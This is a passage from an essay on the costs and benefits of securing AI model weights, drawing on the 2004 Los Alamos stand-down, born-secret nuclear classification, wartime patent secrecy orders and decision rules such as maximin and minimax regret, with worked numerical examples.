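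Many people did decide to retire. Daily Nexus, a University of California student newspaper, reported in 2005 that 178 employees had declared their retirement that year and another 298 retirements were pending, potentially 90% more than the year before. The laboratory's spokesman instead blamed employees' fears for their pensions, after the government decided in 2003 to let other organisations compete with the University of California for the contract to run Los Alamos. *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (Physics Today, 2006) reports that about 95% of employees responded to job offers from the new manager that took over in 2006. Some of those responses may have been refusals, but the mass departure that people had feared does not seem to have happened.

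Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied American weapons scientists since the 1980s, thought the damage lasted. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a summary of his article, reports his view that morale was the worst in the laboratory's history and that the laboratory had become less able to function. He blamed a long series of events, from an espionage scandal in 1999 to the new management's bonuses, and linked a sharp fall in scientific publications to that management. The stand-down was only one of these events, so we can't tell from his argument how much harm it did by itself.

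#### What the review found

The alarm was false, but the laboratory had serious problems. Its teams found more than 3,400 safety and security faults and judged 430 of them serious enough to correct before work resumed. By March 2005 the laboratory had destroyed about 15,000 disks and other removable storage devices holding classified data, and had moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central vaults. NNSA (2005) called the weaknesses in controlling classified material "absolutely unacceptable", even though the disks reported missing had never existed. The agency cut the university's annual fee to $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million.

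The waste is therefore only what the laboratory spent beyond what it needed to find and fix the same faults. Brad Holian, a physicist there, thought a day each on safety and security might have been useful but that two months made no sense. Two days would hardly have been enough to find 3,400 faults, but the laboratory could have inventoried the disks without halting unrelated experiments.

The stand-down is evidence that money and most delay can be recovered, but it happened under favourable conditions. The laboratory had a guaranteed budget, its main customer could accept a new schedule, and no competitor was about to build a better version of its product.

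### When a delay costs the lead

An AI developer does have such competitors. Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival in the main area of competition, so the leader could lose first place after a delay of a few months.

Whether that loss is permanent depends on how AI research develops. Today a company that falls behind can catch up by hiring from its rivals, reading what they publish and picking up ideas that leak. Open-weight developers stay close to the frontier in the same way. Catching up would be harder if AI systems did much of the research, because a company with a better model could use it to build the next one faster.

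Suppose two companies start at the same research speed and each doubles it every six months, because each model helps build the next. One of them pauses for two months and then continues as before. After *t* months, its rival works at 2^(t/6) times the original speed, while the company that paused works at 2^((t−2)/6), so the rival is about 26% faster from then on. The table shows how far behind the delayed company is, measured in months of work at the original speed. It also includes a company that doesn't pause but works 10% more slowly throughout.

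| | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two-month pause, constant research speed | 2 | 2 |
| Two-month pause, speed doubling every six months | 7 | 29 |
| Permanent 10% slowdown, constant research speed | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Permanent 10% slowdown, speed doubling every six months | 4.5 | 34 |

The gap in calendar time is the same with or without the doubling. The company that paused reaches every milestone two months after its rival, and the slower company is 1.2 months behind after one year and 2.4 months behind after two. The disadvantage compounds because a rival can do more with each month of lead as time goes on. A two-month lead might mean a slightly better product today and a much more powerful system later.

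The six-month doubling is an assumption, and there is little evidence on the real figure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. At those rates, a two-month delay would have left a company 16% below its rival's level before and would leave it 29% below now. But progress may have sped up because companies bought more chips and spent more money, so the assessment doesn't show how much AI itself contributes. Research also needs large experiments, which take up scarce chips no matter how quickly AI writes the code. Both points suggest the effect is weaker than in the example.

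Strong compounding would also make theft more harmful. If the leader is six months ahead, a two-month delay still leaves it four months ahead. A rival that steals its best model could erase most of the lead at once and use the model to speed up its own research. The prospect of compounding is therefore a reason to avoid needless delay, but it does not by itself favour weaker security.

As with theft, revenue that moves to a rival is not a loss to society, but the public is worse off if the new leader takes more risks or answers to a hostile government. A developer that calls its lead important for safety should therefore name the rival it expects to overtake it and explain why that rival's lead would be worse.

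### Safety research that comes too late

Strict security can also slow safety research. Much of this research consists of running the strongest available model many times, trying to make it misbehave, and testing whether a monitor notices. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, produces large amounts of data that might reveal something about the weights. A tight limit on data leaving the secure network could stop some of this work.

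The burden may fall on safety researchers first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for stronger protection of internal models such as those without safeguards, which staff use for safety tests, and those deliberately trained to cheat or deceive, which researchers use to study that behaviour. These models would be dangerous if stolen, so the proposal makes sense, but the people who need them every day mostly work on safety.

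If a company releases a model on a fixed date, safety work that security rules delay past that date comes too late to affect the release. Similarly, Los Alamos, which trained international nuclear inspectors twice a year, cancelled one session because of the stand-down, and some inspectors went into the field without the training.

A developer can often prevent this loss by postponing the release until the safety work is done, but it then gives up some of its lead, which it may or may not recover. If the model turns out to be less dangerous than feared, missing safety work on it may do little direct harm. The greater danger is that researchers will not have developed their methods by the time a more dangerous model arrives.

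No one seems to have measured how much safety research has been lost to security rules. A developer could start by counting how many safety experiments its rules delayed or blocked, and how many of those it finished before release.

### How far better design can lower the cost

Brundage argues that companies need not each pay the high cost of security alone. Governments can fund research that no single company would pay for, and companies can publish tools that others reuse. He points to single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services and makes systems safer and more convenient. He also proposes shared, well-documented software that would let employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy its weights.

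Better engineering can greatly reduce the overhead of confidential computing. Brundage understood that the features available when he wrote could not handle models as large as those companies sell. By 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run a model with 229 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, across eight protected chips with an overhead of about 3%. The overhead with standard software was 30–40%, but most of it came from choices that a developer can change without weakening the protection. The model was still much smaller than the largest models, which Brundage thought had trillions of parameters.

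A company can also save by applying strict rules to fewer things. A week after the Los Alamos stand-down began, the Energy Department ordered its other sites to stop using removable classified media until they had counted and secured them. Together, those sites reported costs of $13.2 million, about a ninth of the lower estimate for Los Alamos. GAO could not verify the reports, and the order didn't address the safety problems that Los Alamos also had. But the difference suggests that much of the expense came from stopping work that had nothing to do with the disks. An AI developer could similarly put the strictest controls on the weights and the riskiest internal models while leaving ordinary work alone.

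*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies commit jointly to tightening security. One advantage is that none of them falls behind the others. They can still fall behind a company or country that stays out of the agreement, and the agreement does not recover safety research that all of them have delayed.

Brundage accepts that very good security probably has some irreducible cost, and says nobody will know how low that cost can go until people try to reduce it. Engineers can make encryption faster and approvals quicker, but they can do less to reduce the cost of compartmentalization, which works by keeping researchers from talking to each other.

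## What born-secret classification shows about excess secrecy

Los Alamos lifted its emergency restrictions within a year, but since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. This is the longest-running case of strong protection by default. Its history and that of government secrecy more generally suggest that restrictions last when the people who could lift them gain nothing by doing so.

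### Secret from the moment of creation

For most American government secrets, presidential orders require an official to judge that releasing the information could damage national security, and then to choose one of three classification levels according to how serious the damage would be.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Anything that fits the definition is secret automatically, without anyone deciding to classify it, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified".

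The rule applies to private citizens as well as officials. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that it would cover a weapon design that a Princeton undergraduate worked out alone. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data can be fined or imprisoned if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe it will be used to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

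The 1946 Act let the Atomic Energy Commission release data if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence and security. When Congress rewrote the law in 1954, it relaxed the test to allow release "without undue risk" and told the commission to keep the data under continuous review. The Department of Energy now makes these decisions. It needs the Defense Department's agreement to move information mainly about the military use of weapons into a second category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name.

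*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, describes how this worked in practice. Congress had set up the commission, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, to study government secrecy. Energy Department officials told the commission that 80–90% of the department's classification decisions rested on the Act. Scientists and other scholars complained that the release process was slow and costly, and that it took too little account of what was already public. Three studies that the department commissioned had called for abolishing Formerly Restricted Data, but the category still exists. The Act classifies the information it covers by default and provides a test for declassifying it, but sets no deadline for applying the test to a particular piece of information.

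### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has gone to court only once to stop a publication under the born-secret rule. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it", an article by Howard Morland, a writer and anti-nuclear activist. Morland had worked out the principle behind the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The department sued. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that nobody had disclosed these particular concepts together before.

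Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979, which stopped publication while the case continued. His reasoning resembles the argument for strong weight security. A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press. He chose to risk that smaller loss because a mistaken ruling against the government might open the way to nuclear annihilation, after which nobody would have any use for a free press.

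The injunction held for about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed much of the same information in a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied the subject as a hobby. The government dropped the case because it no longer had a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. The appeals court never ruled, so it remains unsettled whether the government can treat a private person's work from public sources as secret, and whether the First Amendment allows a court to block publication on that ground.

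Warren compared the sizes of the two possible losses, but the value of his injunction also depended on how much it reduced the chance of the larger one. It could do little to reduce that chance, because other people could repeat Morland's research. The lawsuit may even have helped them by suggesting that Morland was close to the truth. An AI developer can make the same mistake if it justifies a security measure by the harm a theft would do, without asking how much the measure reduces the chance of theft.

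### What overclassification costs

Overclassification means keeping information secret unnecessarily or for too long. Nuclear secrets are a small part of the problem, and most of the evidence concerns government secrecy as a whole.

Using separate surveys of government and industry, the Moynihan Commission put the cost of protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion for 1995. *911 commission puts spotlight on secrecy*, a Center for American Progress article from around 2004, cites a later figure from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the government body that monitors classification. ISOO's total for the previous year was $7.5 billion, $1 billion more than the year before that.

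| Estimate | Who paid | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $13.8 billion, published in 1989 | Industry | A trade association extrapolated from 14 large firms |
| $2.9 billion for 1995 | Industry | Officials and companies extrapolated from 23 firms |
| $2.7 billion for fiscal year 1995 | Government | Agencies reported their own costs, without the CIA |
| $7.5 billion for about 2003 | Classification-related costs reported by ISOO | ISOO counted physical security, personnel security and other protection |

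The two industry figures are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong, unless the surveys counted very different things. None of the figures measures the cost of overclassification, because they all include the cost of protecting information that needs to be secret. Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) reports that many agencies linked their rising costs to better facilities and more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a tenth of the $5.6 billion protected things that did not need it, the waste was $560 million a year, rising to $2.8 billion if the share was half.

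Nobody seems to have measured that share well. The commission's *Chairman's Foreword* quotes Senator John Kerry, whose committee had reviewed files on missing American soldiers. He thought that at most a couple of hundred pages in thousands of documents still mattered as secrets. Most of those files were old, though, and newer documents would probably have contained more worth protecting.

#### The backlog

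By 1997 the government held more than 1.5 billion pages that were over 25 years old and still classified, according to the commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*. The commission also estimated that officials had classified information 3.6 million times in 1995. Some of the old pages were still sensitive. The rest couldn't be released until someone had read them, and few agencies considered this part of their main work.

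In 1995 the government began to declassify most old records automatically unless an agency claimed an exemption, which has led to the release of over a billion pages. But the National Archives later had a backlog of about 400 million pages older than 25 years. Some of those pages were waiting to be checked for nuclear information, so the born-secret rule also delayed the release of records on other subjects.

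#### Information that did not reach the right people

Some of the harm from excess secrecy never appears in a budget. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to share information that might have helped stop the attacks. The CIA learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not have them put on a watchlist until late August 2001. The commission said that security rules encouraged too much classification and too many barriers between agencies.

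It is hard to say how much of this failure came from overclassification, because officials also overlooked the importance of what they knew and misunderstood the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations. The case is better evidence against restricting information too tightly within government than against secrecy in general, since the CIA could have told the FBI without telling the public. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, similarly argues that overclassification now limits coordination between agencies and work with allied governments.

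Too much secrecy can also weaken the protection of real secrets. The Moynihan Commission found that many people inside government thought the system classified too much and still failed to protect its most important secrets. If officials see trivial documents marked secret every day, they may stop taking the marking seriously. The commission did not measure this effect, but if it is real, a company that puts its strictest controls on everything could protect its weights less well.

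### The wartime patent orders

The best measurement of secrecy's effect on research comes from patents. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret, and it would then delay granting the patent. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering about one application in 25, for inventions including radar and synthetic rubber. The government cancelled most of the orders on 30 November 1945.

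The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the sudden end of the secrecy orders to study their effects. He identified 6,353 granted patents that had been under the orders and measured how much later invention built on each one by counting how often later patents cited it as related work.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents later received over 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Comparing secret patents directly with open ones would have misled Gross, so he compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same field, then checked whether the secret patents did worse for filing years with longer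 secrecy.

Among inventors who were not working for the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940. Gross found no such pattern in 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, which suggests that the secrecy itself caused the difference.

Inventions by the research office's contractors showed no detectable loss. The contractors could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers, which may explain why. If so, controlled sharing can prevent much of the harm from secrecy.

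The missing citations were mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. Gross concludes that the orders prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the original ideas. He found a similar delay in the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company at the time. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference was no longer significant.

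Some firms took much longer to recover. Firms with a larger share of their wartime patents in a field under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. For 1946–50, Gross's estimate implies that a firm with all its patents in a field under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than a similar firm with almost none. The effect was largest for small firms and firms without government research contracts.

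Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because a firm could have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that firms cut research, since large firms would have been the quickest to switch to trade secrets, and their patenting changed least. He could not estimate the effect on the whole economy. The most restricted fields were growing quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small.

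These results suggest that a developer cannot simply undo excess security. The government had cancelled most of the orders by the end of 1945, but some firms were still avoiding the affected fields 15 years later. An AI company that opens up a restricted research area may likewise find that its best people have built careers elsewhere.

### Why restrictions stay in place

Gross describes wartime officials as generally careful about imposing secrecy, but their procedure made orders much easier to impose than to lift. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed applications could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office could release it early, which took two to six months. One official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe". Of 4,837 orders in the research office's records, only 311 were marked as cancelled.

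The procedure would produce too much secrecy even if every reviewer were good at the job. Suppose each of the four agencies independently judges a harmless invention correctly nine times out of ten. The chance that all four call it harmless is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so they would keep about a third of harmless inventions secret. The same arithmetic would apply to requests to lift an order.

Personal incentives also favor secrecy. The 9/11 Commission observed that officials risked punishment for sharing information and gained little from it, while nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassification. Suppose that releasing a document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 500 units of harm, and that keeping it secret does 2 units of harm to the people who need it. The expected harm from release is half a unit, so releasing it is better. But an official who would be blamed for harm from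 the release, and would never hear about harm from the secrecy, has a strong incentive to keep the document secret.

Incentives may not explain all excess secrecy. The Center for American Progress quotes a man with 30 years in government who thought wrong classification came from ignorance more often than not. Kerry suspected officials had kept some of the files secret to hide politically embarrassing information. Training would help with ignorance and outside review with political concealment, but neither would make it less risky for an honest official to release information.

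Decades of criticism did little to reduce excess secrecy. In testimony to a Senate committee, Goitein (2023) cites a 1957 government commission that had seen papers marked confidential "only by the widest stretch of the imagination". A Defense Department task force said in 1970 that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good. The Moynihan Commission still described the same problem in 1997.

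That commission proposed reversing the default, so that officials would not classify information if they had significant doubt that it needed protection. Secrecy would end after ten years unless an agency showed that it was still necessary. Lin, a computer scientist, has proposed putting a price on each act of classification to give officials an economic reason to classify less. Automatic declassification has had a large effect because records are released unless someone acts to prevent it. But government advisers later complained that its deadlines kept agencies from concentrating on the records people most wanted to see.

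### What secrecy may have achieved

The costs of secrecy would be easier to accept if it had prevented something worse. Gross found some evidence that the wartime secrecy orders kept inventions out of public view. He traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents through later patents and millions of scanned books, and found that their use rose sharply only in 1945, when the orders ended. The word patterns cannot show whether enemy spies obtained the inventions.

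The record for nuclear weapons is harder to interpret. Only nine countries have them 80 years after the first test, and secrecy may have slowed other countries down. But those other countries also faced treaties, political pressure and tight controls on uranium and plutonium, so nobody can tell how much of the delay was due to secrecy. Secrecy did not stop Soviet spies at Los Alamos from passing on the design of an American bomb before the first Soviet test in 1949.

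In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, used public sources to design an atomic bomb on paper. Zhang and Henderson recount that the government classified his work. Phillips concluded that the country needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. If obtaining plutonium is the main obstacle to building a bomb, secrecy about basic designs adds only a little protection. Secrecy may add more when it covers engineering details that take years of testing to work out.

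Even the critics wanted to keep some of this secrecy. The Moynihan Commission thought that the government protected too much and that a shorter list of secrets would be safer, but it put technical information on weapons first among the things officials should still be able to classify. Delaying the spread of nuclear weapons by a few years could also be worth far more than the billions spent on guards and safes, and the critics' figures don't rule that out.

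### Could the same rule cover AI models?

Lawyers have begun to ask whether the Atomic Energy Act already applies to AI. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had pieced the instructions together from public sources. They suggest that the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be born secret if people could extract nuclear information from them. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. No court has ruled on this. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and testing procedures, and they question whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can reconstruct it with AI.

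*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, goes further and treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. It considers model weights unlikely to count as protected speech, but also discusses the constitutional problem of stopping people from publishing, which the *Progressive* case left unsettled. A bill from July 2026 would instead have the Energy Department set up a national programme to test the most advanced AI systems for nuclear risks, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The tests would produce the information a developer needs to decide how much protection a model requires, without making the model secret by law.

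Guarding weights differs from keeping nuclear knowledge secret because weights are a file. Morland could work out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public material, but nobody can reconstruct a frontier model's weights that way. A developer that protects the file well can therefore keep others from obtaining that model. Once someone publishes an equally capable model, though, this protection achieves little, as the injunction did after Hansen's letter appeared.

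A developer can also guard a file without stopping anyone from talking. The born-secret rule and the patent orders both restricted what people could say or publish, and those restrictions caused the loss of follow-on inventions. Gross's results therefore suggest that dividing researchers into compartments or hiding methods from colleagues could do similar harm. They are weak evidence about the drawbacks of a server that lets staff use a model without copying it. A company also has much less to review than the government, since it might have dozens of important models and saved copies rather than billions of pages.

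Security restrictions also hurt a company in a way that they don't hurt a government agency, because slower research helps its competitors. Its managers therefore have a reason to relax security, perhaps too soon. Its security staff, much like a classifying official, have a reason to keep it tight, because they would be blamed for a theft but get no credit for experiments that finished a week earlier. Which group prevails depends on who has the final say. If a law gave that power to government officials, the company could no longer relax its own security, and the officials would have the same reasons to be cautious as the wartime patent reviewers.

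## Choosing a decision rule: expected loss, maximin or minimax regret

A developer that has estimated the harm from a theft and the cost of preventing one must still weigh them against each other without knowing whether its model is dangerous. Decision theory offers several rules for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. Three of the best known (expected loss, maximin and minimax regret) can lead to different decisions from the same estimates.

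### Three rules and one example

Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) set out two of these rules. Wald worked out the average loss that each option would produce in each possible state of the world. Someone who knows how likely each state is can minimise **expected loss** by averaging each option's losses across the states, weighting each loss by the probability of its state, and choosing the option with the lowest result.

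If the probabilities are unknown or do not exist, Wald thought it generally reasonable to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. He called this rule minimax because it minimises the maximum loss. People who count gains instead of losses call it **maximin**, the usual name in debates about regulation.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed **minimax regret** in 1951. The regret of an option in a given state is its loss minus the loss of the best option in that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. A loss that no option would have avoided therefore doesn't count against any of them.

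Suppose a developer can choose low, medium or high security for a model that will turn out to be either ordinary or dangerous. Theft of an ordinary model does 50 units of harm, and theft of a dangerous one does 5,000. All the numbers are invented.

| | Low security | Middle security | High security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the security | 0 | 60 | 500 |
| Chance of theft | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| Loss if the model is ordinary | 20 | 67.5 | 501.5 |
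| Loss if the model is dangerous | 2,000 | 810 | 650 |

Each loss is the cost of the security plus the chance of theft times the harm. For example, the loss with middle security and a dangerous model is 60 + 0.15 × 5,000 = 810.

If the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the rules give these results:

| | Low | Middle | High | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 59.6 | 82.4 | 504.5 | Low |
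| Highest loss (maximin) | 2,000 | 810 | 650 | High |
| Largest regret | 1,350 | 160 | 481.5 | Middle |

Low security could leave the developer 1,350 units worse off than high security, and high security could leave it 481.5 units worse off than low. Middle security is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is always within 160 units of the best.

Three advisers who agreed on every estimate could still recommend three different security levels if each used a different decision rule. Some disputes over whether strong security should be the default may therefore be about which rule to use, and better estimates of theft or harm would not settle them.

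### When expected loss changes its answer

The 2% was an assumption, so it helps to know how much it could change before the developer should choose differently. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, a theft does 50 + 4,950*p* units of harm on average.

Moving from low to middle security costs 60 units and cuts the chance of theft by 25 percentage points. It is worth doing if 0.25 × (50 + 4,950*p*) is more than 60, which means *p* must be above about 3.8%. Moving from middle to high costs another 440 units and cuts the chance by only 12 points, so *p* must be above about 73%. The general formula is:

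**switching probability = (extra cost ÷ cut in the chance of theft − harm if ordinary) ÷ (harm if dangerous − harm if ordinary)**

Middle security is best for any probability between the two, so a developer whose estimates all fall in that range does not have to settle whether the chance of danger is 10% or 60%.

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the switching probabilities. "Never" means that high security would not be worth its cost even if the model were certainly dangerous.

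| Input changed | Low to middle, input halved | Low to middle, input doubled | Middle to high, input halved | Middle to high, input doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if dangerous (5,000) | 7.8% | 1.9% | Never | 36% |
| Harm if ordinary (50) | 4.3% | 2.9% | 73% | 73% |
| Cost of middle security (60) | 1.4% | 8.7% | 78% | 63% |
| Cost of high security (500) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 31% | Never |
| Chance of theft under low security (40%) | 23% | 0.9% | 73% | 73% |
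| Chance of theft under middle security (15%) | 2.7% | 11% | Never | 32% |
| Chance of theft under high security (3%) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 65% | 98% |

Whether to move from low to middle security depends most on the chance of theft under low security. If that chance is 20% instead of 40%, middle security prevents far fewer thefts for the same money, and the switching probability rises from 3.8% to 23%. Whether to move from middle to high security depends mainly on the harm a dangerous model would do, the cost of high security and the chance of theft under middle security. The harm from an ordinary model hardly affects either decision, so a developer need not spend much time estimating it.

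The estimate of harm from a dangerous model could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two. If the harm were 50,000 units, the switching probabilities would fall to about 0.4% and 7%, so a developer that put the chance of danger at 2% should choose middle security. At 500,000 units, they would fall to about 0.04% and 0.7%, and the same developer should choose high security. Minimising expected loss can therefore lead a developer to choose very strong security. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *Maximin* (2020), an article on worst-case thinking in regulation, that preventing a highly improbable outcome can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test if the outcome is bad enough.

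### When nobody knows the probability

A developer may have no good basis for choosing a probability of 2% over 0.2% or 20%. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Some later economists rejected the distinction. Milton Friedman, following Savage's work on personal probability, thought we could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

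Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that choices reveal what people believe, which may have little to do with the real odds. He notes that an observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, but the dogs can still face uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has good grounds for putting the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

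A developer should not leave the danger out of its analysis just because it can't defend an estimate. Leaving it out amounts to entering zero, which is probably the least defensible number. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that ignoring catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can quantify could seriously skew a cost-benefit analysis, and gives runaway AI as an example.

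One old suggestion is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats every possibility as equally likely. In the example this means a 50% chance of danger, which favours middle security. But the answer depends on how the developer divides up the possibilities. Suppose it lists four equally likely kinds of model: ordinary, dangerous in cyberattacks, dangerous in biology, and dangerous because it speeds up a hostile state's AI research. If theft of any dangerous kind does 5,000 units of harm, the chance of danger is now 75% and the developer should choose high security, even though it has learned nothing new about the model. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

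A range of probabilities is more useful. Sunstein describes a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they can't say which benefits are likely, because the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, a developer that puts the chance of danger between 5% and 60% should choose the middle level of security, because that level is best throughout the range.

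A range of 1% to 10% would include the 3.8% at which the answer changes, so the developer would need either better evidence or another way of choosing. Sunstein thinks regulators can usually set some bounds on a probability, such as above 1% but below 5%. Developers can probably do the same for many AI models, since they usually know how a new model compares with the last one they tested.

### When worst-case reasoning is reasonable

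Maximin avoids the problem because it does not use the chance of danger, but this is also its main weakness. In the example, a developer following it would choose high security even if the chance of danger were one in a million, and would almost certainly end up 481.5 units worse off than with low security.

Wald found that, under fairly general conditions, a maximin choice also minimises expected loss for someone who assigns the least favourable probabilities. In the example, those probabilities make danger certain, so a developer that uses maximin to choose high security acts as if it knew its model was dangerous.

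Maximin also gives a different answer if the developer stops averaging over whether a theft happens. At every security level, the worst outcome is that someone steals a dangerous model, which brings the total loss to 5,000 with low security, 5,060 with middle and 5,500 with high. Maximin then favours low security, because no level makes theft impossible and low security costs the least. Anyone who uses maximin to argue for strong security must therefore rely on estimates of the chance of theft, even while refusing to estimate the chance that the model is dangerous.

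#### Gardiner's conditions

Philosophers have tried to say when such caution makes sense. Sunstein traces much of the debate to the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin was a rule for special circumstances and gave three features that make it plausible:

- The probabilities are unknown or very unreliable.
- The person choosing cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
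- The other options could lead to outcomes that the person can hardly accept.

In 2006, Stephen Gardiner turned these into a version of the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harms before they have proof of them. He argued that people should guard against the worst case when all three features are present and the threat is realistic. He illustrated this with a choice between two gambles. In one you receive either $100 or a bullet, and in the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is the better choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

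In the worked example, his conditions support moving from low to middle security much more strongly than moving from middle to high. Moving from low to middle adds 47.5 units of loss if the model is ordinary and prevents 1,190 if it is dangerous. Moving from middle to high adds 434 units if the model is ordinary and prevents only 160 if it is dangerous. The move to high would meet the second condition only if the developer cared very little about those 434 units. If theft of a dangerous model did 50,000 units of harm, the same move would prevent 5,560, and the case for high security would be much stronger.

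#### Objections and replies

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when the probabilities are unknown. He thinks the weakest is that the advice is trivial, because everyone already agrees that people should avoid a catastrophe if they have to give up almost nothing to do so. But real precautions usually require large sacrifices. Preventing every worst case from AI, for example, would mean giving up very large gains in health, safety and money.

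Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for infinitely risk-averse people, who would give up any gain to avoid the smallest chance of a terrible loss. Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that people know the probabilities, and maximin is meant for situations where they don't. He gives a similar reply to the claim that uncertainty does not exist. He thinks the strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare, but he believes that people face it in some cases now.

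He also describes a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and other serious dangers with known probabilities, some as high as 90%. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on preventing one of the catastrophes and have nothing left to prevent the dangers that are almost certain. A developer could make the same mistake by spending its whole security budget on stopping the most capable states from stealing one untested model, while leaving its other models open to theft by ordinary criminals.

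Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people give up to avoid it. Suppose one option could turn out at 10 or −5 and another at 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first, but whether this is sensible depends on what the numbers represent. Caution is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a human life than if it is a small sum of money. He concludes that strong protection against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability is reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

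*There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner more directly. It disputes his claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. On this view, no single rule can capture precaution. That fits how companies already protect weights, using measures such as access logs, staff checks and limits on outgoing data that no one derived from a single formula. But the view does not help a developer decide how much to spend on these measures.

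*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. Ambiguity aversion means assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody can give precise ones. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes because they are bad. A developer's reason for choosing high security affects when it should reduce that security. If it chose high security because it could not estimate the chance of catastrophe, a reliable estimate of 2% removes that reason, but a developer that especially wants to avoid catastrophe may reasonably keep the same security at a known 2%.

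Hopster, who writes about decisions under climate uncertainty, found only one point on which all the scholars debating precaution, supporters and critics alike, seemed to agree: it requires a realistic threat. Theft of weights is clearly a realistic threat, but danger from a particular model may not be, because a small model less capable than those anyone can download gives a thief little new power. A developer should therefore not apply worst-case reasoning to every file it produces.

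#### Setting a limit

A developer can also decide which outcomes it will not accept and choose the cheapest option that avoids them. Wald thought it might be desirable to limit some errors in this way when the possible errors are completely different in kind, as when one causes deaths and another loses money.

If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the overall chance that it is dangerous and gets stolen is 0.8% under low security, 0.3% under middle and 0.06% under high. A developer that will accept at most a 0.5% chance should choose middle security. If it does not trust the 2% estimate, it can instead limit the chance of theft for any model that might be dangerous. With a limit of 20% it would choose middle security, and with a limit of 5%, high.

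Most people seem comfortable with this kind of compromise. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which people chose how to divide goods and services. Most preferred to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum for everyone, rather than simply maximise the average or do the best for the worst-off. These choices do not prove that the approach is rational. Its practical advantage for a company is that managers have to state how much risk of losing a dangerous model they will accept, and others can then question the number.

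### How regret depends on the list of options

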